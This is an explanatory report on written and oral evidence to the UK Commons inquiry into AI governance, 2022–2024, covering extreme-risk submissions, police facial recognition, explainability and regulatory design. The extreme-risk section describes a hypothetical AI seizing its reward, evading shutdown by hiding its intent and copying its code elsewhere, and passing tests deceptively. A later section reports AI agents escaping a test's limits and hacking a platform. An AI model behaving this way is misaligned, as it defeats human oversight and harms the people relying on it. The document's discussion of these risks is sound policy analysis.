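# Written evidence from research institutes and civil society to the House of Commons inquiry on the governance of AI, 2022–2024

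## What did the inquiry ask, and who sent evidence?

Between October 2022 and May 2024, a UK House of Commons committee ("the Committee") examined how the country should govern artificial intelligence (AI). It invited written submissions from the public, published more than 100 of them and questioned 33 witnesses. It issued an interim report in August 2023 and a final report in May 2024. The Committee opened the inquiry as the Science and Technology Committee and became the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023, after the government set up a department of that name.

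Universities and companies sent more than half of the submissions. Research institutes and rights groups sent fewer. A handful came from researchers who work on extreme risks, meaning very large harms that AI might cause, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Most authors wrote in November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four months before the government published its main statement of AI policy.

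### What a select committee can do

A departmental select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines one government department's spending, policies and administration. It has up to 11 members, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains that ministers cannot sit on it because it exists to hold them to account.

Written evidence is a submission that a parliamentary committee accepts and usually publishes. Anyone may send it. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) asks for short, original papers in plain English that give facts from the author's own work and state what the author wants the government to do. Committees use these papers when they choose witnesses, frame questions and write their conclusions. They list every contributor at the back of the report, and the guidance warns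 that being listed does not mean a contributor agrees with the report.

A committee cannot make anyone act on its recommendations. The government has undertaken to reply to each report within two months, but the Institute for Government notes that replies often come late. The reply to the interim report took eleven weeks.

Select committees also cease to exist when Parliament dissolves for a general election, and any draft report they have not agreed by then goes unpublished. The Committee agreed its final report on 23 May 2024, with an election approaching. Five members attended that meeting, all Conservatives. Eight members, including three from Labour, had attended when the Committee agreed its interim report. The minutes record no vote against either report.

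### The questions

The Committee announced the inquiry on 20 October 2022, UKAuthority reported, a few hours before Liz Truss resigned as Conservative leader. The launch statement, which the law firm Wiggin summarised in *House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launches inquiry*, named three worries: biased algorithms, a lack of openness about where organisations use AI, and the difficulty of challenging an automated decision. Whittaker, in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry*, set out the six questions in the call for evidence. In paraphrase, they were:

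- how well current governance of AI in the UK works, and where it is strong or weak, including for research;
- what would make AI easier for the public to see and understand;
- how public bodies and companies should check decisions that involve AI, and whether people have adequate means to contest them;
- how to regulate the use of AI, and who should oversee it;
- whether existing law is fit for AI, especially for decisions, and whether the remedy is new legislation or better guidance;
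- what the UK can learn from other countries.

The typical case behind these questions is an algorithm that makes a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or job application. None of the six questions mentions extreme risks or foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Commons guidance is that submissions should keep to an inquiry's terms of reference, so anyone who wanted to discuss either subject had to do so under a general question about regulation or law.

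### What the government had proposed

Authors writing in November 2022 had one main government document to respond to, a July 2022 policy paper that outlined a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI (the 2022 policy paper). The government proposed leaving the regulation of AI to the existing regulators of each field (the sectoral approach) and giving them a set of common principles. Regulators would consider how an organisation used AI and the likely effects, and would concentrate on cases with clear evidence of real risk. Computer Weekly reported that the government also used the paper to criticise the European Union's planned AI Act, arguing that it lacked granularity and would hinder innovation.

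Some of the evidence followed that paper closely, including the submission from BCS, the professional body for computing. BCS (2022) sent it on the day of the deadline, used the Committee's six questions as section headings, and said the content came from its earlier response to the government's consultation on the policy paper. It welcomed the wider remit for existing regulators and the common principles, and called a light-touch approach sensible for a technology still in its early stages. It disagreed on some points, asking for the principles to cover foreseeable exceptional circumstances and software supply chains that cross borders, and for the government to keep divergence from the EU's rules to a minimum.

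BCS also supplied survey data, as the guidance encourages. In a 2018 survey of more than 4,400 BCS members, 24% rated ethical practice in their own organisation as low and 32% as high. In a 2020 YouGov poll of about 2,000 UK adults, 53% trusted no organisation to use algorithms to make decisions about them. BCS was most worried about systems that process data in real time, learn as they run and reach consequential decisions by a route that is hard to uncover. BCS's eight-page submission does not mention language models.

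Connected by Data, a campaign for community control over data, answered the same six questions in a submission dated November 2022 without referring to the policy paper. It criticised the UK's data protection law and a bill then before Parliament that would have loosened the limits on automated decisions.

The Committee had expected a fuller statement of policy before the end of 2022. The government published it, as a white paper, on 29 March 2023. The white paper kept the sectoral approach and set out five principles for regulators to apply:

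- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
- contestability and redress.

The principles would have no statutory force at first. Each regulator would interpret them for its own field, with help from what the white paper called central functions, such as risk monitoring and horizon scanning. The government said it expected to need a law later. According to a Committee press release carried by Wired-Gov, the white paper said this law would oblige regulators to "have due regard to the principles". This possible duty became one of the main points of argument in the rest of the inquiry.

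The sectoral approach carried over from one document to the next, so most of the 2022 evidence about it still applied in 2023. A submission written for the November deadline cannot be a comment on the due regard duty or the central functions, even if its proposals closely resemble them.

### The order of events

The inquiry's UK Parliament page, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, lists the deadline for written evidence as 11:59pm on 25 November 2022. It also lists the dates when the inquiry opened and closed and when its reports appeared.

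| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Government publishes the 2022 policy paper |
| 20 October 2022 | Inquiry opens |
| 25 November 2022 | Deadline for written evidence |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 25 January 2023 | First public hearing |
| 29 March 2023 | Government publishes the white paper |
| 31 August 2023 | Committee publishes the interim report |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; government replies to the interim report |
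| 13 December 2023 | Last public hearing |
| 28 May 2024 | Committee publishes the final report; inquiry closes |

ChatGPT changed the subject of the inquiry while it was under way. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), opens with a paragraph that the MPs had ChatGPT write, and its first substantive chapter deals with foundation models. Authors who said little about such models in November 2022 were answering the inquiry's original questions, so their submissions are poor evidence of what they thought about foundation models a year later.

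Some submissions did arrive after the deadline. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, gives its response a file name dated 2 December 2022 on its page *UK Parliament consultation* (2022). Carnegie UK (2022), a charitable foundation, dates its own copy December 2022, although the evidence number, GAI0041, falls among those of papers sent for the deadline. (Every submission to this inquiry has a number that begins with GAI.)

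Seven papers in the interim report's list, numbered from GAI0114 to GAI0121, probably came later still, since their document numbers on Parliament's website are much higher than those of the other papers. One of them, GAI0116, is a second paper by Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, who had been the first witnesses to appear in January 2023. It may have been written after ChatGPT's release.

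The final report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists ten more papers. Four came from regulators: the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom and the Electoral Commission. The others came from the insurer Zurich UK, the company Milestone Systems, the Royal College of Radiologists (its second), the copyright scholar Hayleigh Bosher, Ruchika Joshi of the Harvard Kennedy School, and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child sexual abuse material online. None came from an AI research institute or civil liberties group, so nearly all the written evidence from those groups predates the white paper.

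### Who wrote, and in whose name

The interim report lists 103 entries. Sorted by the names on the list, they fall into these groups:

| Type of author | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers and departments | 36 | Oxford Internet Institute; Minderoo Centre, Cambridge |
| Companies and trade bodies | 25 | DeepMind; Google; Microsoft; techUK |
| Rights groups, charities and campaigns | 13 | Liberty; Big Brother Watch; Public Law Project |
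| Professional and learned bodies | 10 | BCS; Royal Academy of Engineering |
| Public bodies | 7 | ICO; National Physical Laboratory |
| Research institutes | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute; Institute for the Future of Work |
| Trade unions | 2 | Equity; TUC |
| Others | 5 | private individuals; Lord Clement-Jones with a co-author |

Some entries could fit in either of two groups, so another reader might classify a few differently. Two entries cover two papers each, which brings the total number of submissions to 105. The Alliance for Intellectual Property appears twice. Google and DeepMind, which Google's parent company owns, wrote separately, and two government departments sent a joint paper. Contributors chose whether to write, so the counts are weak evidence of the balance of expert opinion.

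Research institutes and rights groups together make up 18 of the 103 entries. The researchers concerned with extreme risks account for three, and in all three individuals signed the evidence:

- Cohen and Osborne wrote as a doctoral student and a professor at Oxford (GAI0046 and GAI0116).
- Haydn Belfield, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Giulio Corsi, of two Cambridge research centres, wrote with José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València (GAI0094). One of the two is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but the centre itself is not an author.
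- Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, wrote with Richard Moulange, then a PhD student at Cambridge (GAI0071).

The third of these is easily mistaken for an institutional submission because CLTR, a think tank, presents the recommendations on its website. However, CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* says that Whittlestone "co-authored" the evidence, which matches the Committee's list.

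The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, has no submission in its own name on either list, but two people with posts there submitted evidence. David Leslie (GAI0113) gave both his Turing title, director of ethics and responsible innovation research, and his chair at Queen Mary University of London. Marion Oswald (GAI0012) is listed by name alone, and only the witness list, from her appearance in May 2023, connects her with the Turing and with Northumbria University. Any citation of "the Turing's evidence" to this inquiry therefore refers to one of these two submissions. The institute did submit evidence in its own name to a separate inquiry into large language models in September 2023 (The Alan Turing Institute, 2023).

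The Ada Lovelace Institute (GAI0086), Liberty (GAI0081), Big Brother Watch (GAI0088) and the Public Law Project (GAI0069) wrote as organisations, so their papers can be read as institutional positions. Of the four, only the Ada Lovelace Institute also gave evidence at a hearing, where its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, appeared alongside Oswald on 24 May 2023.

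## What did the AI safety researchers say about extreme risks?

The three groups of researchers who wrote about extreme risks had different concerns. Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange wrote about weapons and war. Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently capable AI system could act against the people running it. The Committee quoted Haydn Belfield and his colleagues on foundation models and diplomacy. It quoted all three groups only briefly, so what follows about their papers is based on those quotations, CLTR's summary and the hearing at which MPs questioned Cohen and Osborne, not the submissions themselves.

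### Weapons, escalation and deterrence

Whittlestone and Moulange (GAI0071) described ways in which AI could threaten national or international security. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee picked out three of them in its interim report: AI could help someone develop a new biological or chemical weapon, cause a conflict to escalate unintentionally, or undermine nuclear deterrence. These risks arise when someone misuses the technology, or when governments rely on it too much or fear what a rival can do with it, and none requires an AI system with aims of its own.

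Alongside these scenarios, the Committee cited Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, who had spoken to a House of Lords committee in June 2023. He called AI the future of defence capability but did not expect it to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had. His doubt concerns deterrence, not the scenario in which AI helps a small group make a biological weapon.

CLTR lists three recommendations from the submission. Whittlestone and Moulange wanted a wider set of institutions around the regulators to supply expertise and find and close gaps in regulation. They asked the government to consider that extreme risks may need more cross-cutting and anticipatory regulation, especially as AI becomes more capable. They also wanted the UK to work with other countries on shared risks.

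The request for cross-cutting and anticipatory rules was the hardest to reconcile with the 2022 policy paper. Cross-cutting rules conflict with the paper's sectoral approach, and anticipatory rules come before there is clear evidence of real risk, while the government wanted regulators to concentrate on risks with such evidence. There is little such evidence of the risk from a new kind of weapon until somebody has made it. CLTR worded the request mildly, saying that the government should "consider" that such rules "may be needed". In its summary, CLTR did not call for a new AI regulator or a ban on any kind of system.

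### Foundation models and the UK as a bridge

The interim report's chapter on the technology opens with a description of foundation models by Belfield and his colleagues (GAI0094), who called them "large, costly, wide-capability" models and gave OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as examples. Both models predate ChatGPT. So some contributors were already writing about foundation models, although the inquiry's questions did not mention them.

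The description points to a difficulty for the sectoral approach, because a regulator of medicines or banking deals with a foundation model only after someone has adapted it for that field. A fault in the original model can affect several fields at once.

The Committee also took up this submission's idea that the UK could influence the global discussion of AI regulation and act as "a bridge between different systems". The EU was negotiating a law that sorted AI systems by risk and banned some uses, whereas the White House had published a non-binding set of principles in October 2022. Another contributor, the British and Irish Law Education Technology Association, expected the EU and the United States to set the standards in practice. Even then, the UK might be able to broker between them.

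Neither passage describes a danger. Most of the authors worked at Cambridge centres that study existential risk and the future of intelligence, but the Committee quoted them on the technology and on diplomacy, so the quotations do not show how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Why a reward could set a system against its operators

Cohen and Osborne (GAI0046 and GAI0116) answered MPs' questions on 25 January 2023. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), their written evidence covered the economic value of different types of AI. They also used the words "catastrophic" and "existential risk" in what the Conservative MP Aaron Bell called the "slightly bleaker part" of that evidence.

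Cohen explained the bleaker part to MPs by comparing AI with animals. His argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can train an AI system by giving it a reward, a signal that it has done well. The system learns to choose actions that bring the reward, as a dog learns to earn treats.
2. The reward is separate from the task. A dog that finds the treat cupboard can feed itself without doing what its owner wants.
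3. The trainer keeps control of the reward only while the trainee is too weak to take it. Someone who went into the woods to train a bear with a bag of treats would probably lose the bag.
4. An AI system that could gain power in the world and interfere with its own feedback would therefore do so. Its algorithm would be the same as before, but its behaviour would look completely different, because it would no longer need to please anyone to get the reward.
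5. Having secured the reward, the system would put as much energy as it could into protecting it, and would leave none for people.

Cohen concluded that superhuman AI, by which he meant AI better than people at almost any task, "could kill everyone". He argued that this could happen without malice if a system planned over a long period, pursued only its reward and was powerful enough to seize it.

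Osborne told a similar story about a real dog. In Paris in 1908, people gave a dog a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and it began pushing children into the river so that it could rescue them. He meant that AI pursues the goals people state, which may not be the goals they want. Unlike Cohen's superhuman system, the Paris dog still depended on people for its reward.

Cohen thought MPs would find it hard to accept that AI could become as good at outwitting people in geopolitics as it already was in games. Osborne gave them some reason for doubt, saying that real decisions are much messier than games, which have explicit rules, plenty of recorded examples and usually no hidden information. ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with a pair of scissors and a sticking plaster. But Osborne took these to be the limits of current systems, and he called the bleak scenario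 realistic. Intelligence had let humans transform the earth, and he thought a technology that captured it would threaten people as people had threatened the dodo.

Cohen argued that only some algorithms are dangerous in this way, so the law should restrict only those. He wanted to restrict "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". He excluded systems that only make predictions. He also excluded systems that imitate people, because he thought an imitator would be no more likely to take over than the person it imitated. Regulators would examine the algorithm's design, because he doubted that anyone could see what a finished model was "thinking". Under this approach, Parliament would also not have to define AI.

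Cohen's plan was very different from the government's, which was to regulate AI according to its use. Osborne was closer to the government on this point. He approved of the 2022 policy paper's definition of AI and told MPs to judge each application on its merits. Cohen's distinction between safe and dangerous designs was also less clear than it sounded, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT first to predict text and then with rewards based on human ratings.

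### What the MPs made of it

Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative who co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI, asked why people could not simply pull the plug. Cohen replied that they could with current systems, but that a system much cleverer than people would avoid raising suspicion while they still had that option. It might begin by copying its code to a machine nobody knew about. Metcalfe called the scenario unrealistic and asked whether developers could instead check that a system behaved predictably. Cohen thought such checks were useful in some settings but of little help against a catastrophe, since, according to the fourth step of his argument, a system may behave well in tests only because it cannot yet do anything else.

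Bell compared the worry about AI to the fear that the particle accelerator at CERN might end the universe. Cohen answered that academics had looked closely at the CERN fear and dismissed it, but the closer they looked at the worry about AI, the more it held up. Cohen's answer overstated the agreement among researchers, many of whom thought the danger was remote.

Bell also doubted that regulation could work, since it would have to be global and nobody would be forced to obey it. Cohen asked him to imagine a button on Mars labelled "geopolitical dominance" that actually killed everyone. If every country knew what the button did, Cohen argued, none would race to press it. Osborne added that countries had controlled the use of nuclear weapons for several decades, even though those weapons also promised a strategic advantage. He said they might do the same for AI if they came to see it as equally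 dangerous.

Both answers assume that governments will first agree about the danger, and Osborne's other evidence suggested that they were far from doing so. He described an AI arms race between the United States and China and among technology companies, and said Google had publicly stated that it was willing to accept more risk because of competition from OpenAI. The Committee's interim report noted that reaching a shared understanding and setting up an inspection system, like those for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge. Cohen's remark about copied code suggests one difficulty, which is that software is much easier to hide than a nuclear reactor.

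### How likely, how soon and what to do

None of the three groups is on record as giving the inquiry a probability for these risks. Cohen came closest to giving a date. He was confident only that superhuman AI would not arrive in the next month or so. He thought it was at least several years away, with a small chance of it arriving within five years, and said it might take another 60. He also warned that the world might look quite ordinary a few months beforehand, and concluded that the government should prepare for an early arrival. Osborne thought AI might match or far exceed human abilities this century but did not think this was imminent. Whittlestone and Moulange tied their advice to advancing capabilities, and CLTR's summary gives no date. Their weapons scenario does not require superhuman AI, so it could happen well before Cohen's.

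The researchers' proposals are easier to combine than their fears. Whittlestone and Moulange wanted stronger institutions and wider rules, Cohen wanted to prohibit certain designs, and Osborne wanted governments to adopt the precautionary principle and try to gain time. All three groups wanted the UK to work with other countries.

The government was less worried about the most extreme outcome. Its white paper described the existential risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most tasks, as "high impact but low probability". Cohen could have accepted that description, because he argued for preparing early on the grounds that the outcome would be very bad and its timing was largely unknown. He and the government disagreed about how much to do about an unlikely disaster. In an October 2023 paper on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models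 of the day, the government judged that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely.

Joelle Pineau, then vice-president of AI research at Meta, objected on different grounds. In remarks the Committee quoted from *MIT Technology Review*, she said that a focus on artificial general intelligence prevents rational discussion of other outcomes and "takes the oxygen out of the room". Her objection is about attention, so Cohen's argument could be sound even if she was right. The written evidence shows little sign of extreme risks crowding out other topics, since they were the concern of three of the 103 entries. MPs and witnesses at the January hearing also spent much of their time on bias, policing, jobs and healthcare. Her warning better fits the public debate of mid-2023, after prominent researchers and company leaders had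 signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

### CLTR's position in August 2023

Whittlestone returned to the subject nine months after the deadline in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), which CLTR published with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. Her co-authors included Shahar Avin, who had signed the Cambridge submission. The paper was written after ChatGPT and the white paper came out, so its proposals belong to a later debate than the evidence sent in 2022.

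They divided the life of an AI system into three stages: design, training and testing; first deployment; and longer-term spread through society. They argued that if general-purpose systems kept improving quickly, it might become impossible to foresee every risk in every sector where people used them. Governments would therefore need measures at the earlier stages, covering how companies develop and first release certain models. This explains the case for cross-cutting and anticipatory rules more fully than CLTR's summary of the 2022 submission does. The wording in August 2023 was also firmer, stating that the extra measures "will be needed", whereas in 2022 it was that such rules "may be needed".

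The proposals had also become more specific. Janjeva and colleagues wanted developers to report more about their models to regulators, assess the impact of frontier systems before release and monitor them afterwards. They asked the government to explore licensing, registration and legal liability. They also proposed "red lines" to keep autonomous agents, which set themselves a series of tasks until they reach a goal, out of critical infrastructure such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. This rule addressed part of a problem raised in the 2022 submission, that AI might undermine deterrence.

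The researchers partly agreed with Pineau on existential risk. They thought it was often more useful to classify risks by something other than whether they were existential, and said that present-day harms remained largely unaddressed. They wanted policymakers to learn from people whom AI had already harmed. They still considered distant risks, and placed them in the same framework as immediate ones.

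### The warnings in 2026

The warning about control has gained the most support from events. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the Committee's current chair, Chi Onwurah, described the incident and asked the AI minister whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Onwurah did not say why the agents had done it, so the incident is stronger evidence that AI can escape its limits than it is for Cohen's argument about rewards. In September Lloyd (2026) reported that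 an expert at the AI company Anthropic had warned of catastrophe and that the Prime Minister had acknowledged risks. On weapons, an MP asked in January whether the government had set a threshold of dangerous capability that would make it act. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2026), describing the management of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, including setting thresholds, as a shared task. Osborne's comparison with arms control is still used. In a House of Lords debate on superintelligent AI on 29 January 2026, a speaker cited the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that rival states can reach agreement in turbulent times.

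## What did the Ada Lovelace Institute, Turing researchers and rights groups want from regulation?

Most of the research institutes and rights groups wrote about AI that organisations were already using, such as facial recognition cameras and software that ranks job applicants. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted or summarised most of these submissions only briefly in its interim report, as it did with the safety researchers' papers.

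### Data and duties

The Ada Lovelace Institute (Ada), an independent research institute that studies how data and AI affect society, wrote about who can build AI and who should be accountable for it (GAI0086). Ada argued that certain companies led the field because they already held the large amounts of data needed to train a powerful model. Companies without such data have to create it. Andrew Hopkins, chief executive of the drug discovery firm Exscientia, told MPs that 40% of its staff were laboratory biologists who generated data.

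Ada proposed a law that would make large technology companies give researchers access to their data, so that a wider range of people could develop AI. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Committee that university researchers risked falling behind private developers as the need for computing power grew. Without enough computing power, researchers could study the companies' data but would struggle to build a rival model.

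Ada also wanted developers, providers (including intermediaries) and end users to have obligations once a system was in use. Hiring software shows why obligations on one party may not be enough. The Committee cited evidence from the software company Sage Group (GAI0108) about employment tools that link women's names with traditionally female jobs. Such a fault could pass from developer to provider to end user as follows. The duties are illustrative, because the Committee recorded the three parties but not what Ada wanted each to do.

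1. A developer trains a model on text in which most nurses are women and most engineers are men. Only the developer can examine that text or change the training, so it would have a duty to look for the bias and tell its customers about it.
2. A provider builds the model into recruitment software. It knows what the software is for, so it could test identical applications under men's and women's names before selling it.
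3. An employer, the end user, ranks applicants with the software. It sees the real shortlists, so it could compare how men and women fare and have a person review rejections.

A rejected applicant knows only that the employer turned her down, and the employer may be unable to inspect the data that caused the fault. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, also said it is hard to identify who is responsible for discrimination, because different organisations influence a system as they develop, buy and apply it (GAI0060).

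DeepMind also supported shared responsibility (GAI0100). It wanted responsibility divided according to which part of the system was most likely to cause harm and what each company could do about it in practice. That test could favour developers of general-purpose models, who could say they never knew an employer would use their model for hiring.

### Oswald and Leslie

Marion Oswald, a lawyer who studies how the police and intelligence agencies use data, called in her submission (GAI0012) for a "context-specific and nuanced approach". She wanted rules suited to each setting, which resembles the government's plan. However, when the Committee asked her about the phrase in May 2023, she said she was not in favour of relying only on high-level principles and hoping that everyone could interpret them, particularly in policing.

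The Committee did not cite David Leslie's submission (GAI0113) in the interim report's chapters on the technology and its benefits, or in the passages on bias, privacy and explanation. Big Innovation Centre's *Feedback on the AI White Paper* (2023) records that Leslie spoke about the white paper to a parliamentary group on 13 June 2023, but those remarks were not evidence to this inquiry.

### Facial recognition

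Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, accepted that the Human Rights Act, the Data Protection Act and the Equality Act protect individual rights (GAI0088). But it complained that organisations often used systems that did not adequately respect those rights, citing police use of live facial recognition. The Committee cited evidence from Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, that police systems recognise some ethnic groups less well than others (GAI0081). Liberty (2022) also referred to the algorithm behind the 2020 A-level grades, a visa algorithm that the Home Office abandoned after campaigners sued, and a police gangs database that the ICO found had breached data protection law.

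Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The software scores how similar two faces are and alerts an officer if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the software finds more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more people who are not on it.

Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, gave the Committee the force's figures on 24 May 2023. The force had sent out camera vans six times that year, in Camden, in Islington and at the coronation. The cameras produced four correct alerts and no false ones, and officers made two arrests. Watchlists usually held 8,000 or 9,000 faces. The system blurred and deleted the face of anyone who did not match, and the force deleted each watchlist within 24 hours.

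Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, told Chiswick that 81% of the people flagged by live facial recognition were innocent, a figure Chiswick did not recognise. Four correct alerts are too few to show that the system rarely makes mistakes. If half of all alerts were false, four in a row would still be correct about one time in 16. If 81% were false, this would happen only about once in 770 times, so the system was probably more accurate in 2023 than Butler's figure implies.

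Butler also asked for the ethnic make-up of the watchlists. Chiswick could not provide it because the force deleted the watchlists and saw no policing purpose in analysing them by ethnicity. The make-up matters even if the cameras are accurate, because a watchlist with too many people from one group will lead officers to stop more people from that group.

The National Physical Laboratory, a publicly funded measurement laboratory, had tested the software for the force. Its scientist Tony Mansfield said the software made no errors when searching past images or checking a photograph an officer had taken in the street. In live use it recognised about 90% of the people it should have. It did best with Asian women and worst with black women, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. But at low thresholds it showed a bias against black people. Oswald told MPs that at a threshold of 0.56,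 22 of the 33 people the system wrongly identified were black.

Big Brother Watch drew on the same tests in a report published the day before the hearing, separately from its submission. It said the bias was statistically significant below a threshold of 0.6, and that the force had often used lower thresholds, as low as 0.55 in 2017 and 2018. Mansfield believed the force had not been using the settings that showed bias. Both could be right if the force had since raised its threshold. But Big Brother Watch said the force's policy suggested the threshold could vary, so officers might lower it again.

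Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute praised the force for submitting to the tests but pointed out that no law clearly required them. The results applied to one version of one system at one setting, and might not hold in poor light or with worse photographs.

The Court of Appeal had already ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police used live facial recognition unlawfully against Ed Bridges. Chiswick said the ruling meant the force now needed a reason for each location and for each person on a watchlist. She wanted simpler oversight, and doubted that Parliament should legislate for each technology, because each would have changed by the time the law was ready. Her objection applies less to a general duty to test, which would not depend on how a particular system works.

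### Explanation and redress

The Public Law Project, a legal charity that helps people use the law against public bodies, told the Committee that making AI easier to explain would increase public trust in it (GAI0069). One of the charity's five priorities for 2022–25 was to make the government's use of new technology transparent and fair (*Governance of AI*, 2023).

A group of researchers and medical professionals in Birmingham was less insistent on explanation (GAI0055). They said other parts of medicine were already "relatively black box", meaning that nobody can fully explain how they work. They considered explanation desirable, but not "an absolute requirement" for an AI tool that had proved safe and effective.

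The two bodies had different kinds of decision in mind. A trial can show that a treatment works for most patients even if doctors do not know why. Someone who has lost a benefit wants to know whether the decision was right in her own case, which the system's average accuracy does not show. She cannot easily challenge the decision without knowing which facts counted against her.

Trials have limits too. Mihaela van der Schaar, a Cambridge professor who works on AI in medicine, warned the Committee that medical data are sometimes biased, so a tool with good overall results might still work badly for some patients. Requiring explanations also has a drawback if, as the Committee reported, citing the law firm Burges Salmon (GAI0064), the best-performing models are likely to be the hardest to explain. Shadbolt rejected the idea that future systems must be black boxes, calling it "a counsel of despair".

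This disagreement is a good argument for a sectoral approach. A medicines regulator could ask for trials, while the rules for public authorities could require reasons for each decision.

### Work, insurance and a say for those affected

Connected by Data thought AI governance in the UK relied largely on self-regulation, and that existing legal limits on automated decisions were ineffective (GAI0052). It wanted people and communities affected by AI to have a right to take part in developing and governing it. It also wanted organisations representing them to be able to act on their behalf, with meaningful penalties and redress.

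The Committee cited its submission on racial bias in insurance pricing. The case for acting as a group is clear there, because each customer sees only her own quote, while an organisation that collected quotes from many customers could find out whether people of one ethnic group were paying more.

In its later response to the white paper, the TUC asked for something similar at work. Employers would have a statutory duty to consult unions before introducing high-risk AI, and public money would pay for training union representatives. Consultation could expose a bad system before it affected anyone, but it would help rejected job applicants less because they have no union at the company.

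### Open data and open source

Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of copyright licences, shared Ada's concern about concentration and wanted the ability to develop and use AI to be "widely distributed, rather than concentrated among a narrow few" (GAI0015). The law Ada wanted would have opened companies' data to researchers, whereas Creative Commons wanted high-quality data sets open to all. It also argued that open-source AI, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse, made it easier for newcomers to develop their own systems.

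OpenAI had cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding GPT-4's technical details. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said it would at some point be quite easy to cause a great deal of harm with such models. A company's wish to stay competitive does not give a regulator a reason to protect its secrets. The safety argument is stronger for the most powerful models than for the data sets Creative Commons had in mind.

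Copyright was another obstacle. In February 2023, after criticism from the creative industries, the government withdrew a plan to let anyone copy protected works for text and data mining, including to train AI. In a late submission, the Library and Archives Copyright Alliance told the Committee that the withdrawal would stop the UK from making the most of AI (GAI0120). UK Music argued that AI developers should ask permission, like anyone else who uses other people's work.

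### New law or existing regulators

These bodies mostly accepted that AI needs different rules in different settings, but they disagreed about whether existing regulators and laws were enough. BCS broadly supported the government's plan, although it said that UK standards of AI governance were "not uniformly high". The Birmingham group's view also fits a system in which a medical regulator judges the evidence. Ada and Connected by Data wanted powers or rights that only Parliament could create.

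Big Brother Watch's evidence makes the choice harder. If organisations already break the laws that protect people's rights, another law may not help unless somebody enforces it, and principles with no legal force would help even less. The safety researchers wanted the government to make new rules before harm occurred, whereas rights groups could point to people AI had already affected.

After the white paper came out, the Public Law Project (2023) welcomed the introduction of AI regulation but was concerned that the government had not considered some specific risks. The charity wanted public authorities to use automated decisions only with adequate legal authority.

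### The hearing of 24 May 2023

Birtwistle told the Committee that the white paper's context-specific approach had many advantages, but doubted that it would work everywhere. Recruitment had no regulator of its own, so it was unclear who would apply the principles to hiring software. Policing had the opposite problem, as a House of Lords report had counted 30 bodies with some role in overseeing police technology.

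Birtwistle was also concerned that regulating AI would need funding on a scale similar to that of existing regulators, whether one regulator or several did the work. The Civil Aviation Authority had £140 million a year, the nuclear regulator £90 million and the rail and road regulator £36 million. He questioned whether regulation of general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT could wait for the government's timetable, which allowed more than a year to put the principles into practice.

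Oswald argued that general principles were not enough for the police, and gave the example of an analyst who uses AI to find new members of a criminal gang. The data might show that somebody was often on the same street as a known member, which may mean nothing. Oswald said the system tends to treat such information as either good or bad, and may wrongly link an innocent person to the gang. The police therefore need to understand the data before they build the tool. Oswald also questioned the white paper's focus on how people use AI, because some technologies, such as software that is supposed to detect emotions, rest on doubtful science however they are used.

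A bill then before Parliament would have abolished the biometrics commissioner, the surveillance camera commissioner and the government's code of practice on surveillance cameras. Chiswick thought fewer bodies would make oversight simpler. Birtwistle replied that this would not necessarily make the rules clearer. In the Bridges case, the court had found the legal framework inadequate even with the code in place. Ada wanted one regulatory function within the ICO to set standards for systems that use biometric data such as faces, and to keep a public register of their use by public bodies.

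Both witnesses wanted police forces to be required eventually to publish details of the algorithms they use, under an existing government standard. When Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, asked for a single recommendation, Oswald proposed a law on police AI, with an independent body to advise on each project from start to finish. Birtwistle asked for a clearer commitment to funding in the white paper.

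### Ada's 18 recommendations

The Ada Lovelace Institute developed these points in *Regulating AI in the UK*, a briefing of 18 July 2023 that was separate from its submission and written eight months after the deadline. The briefing groups 18 recommendations under three tests.

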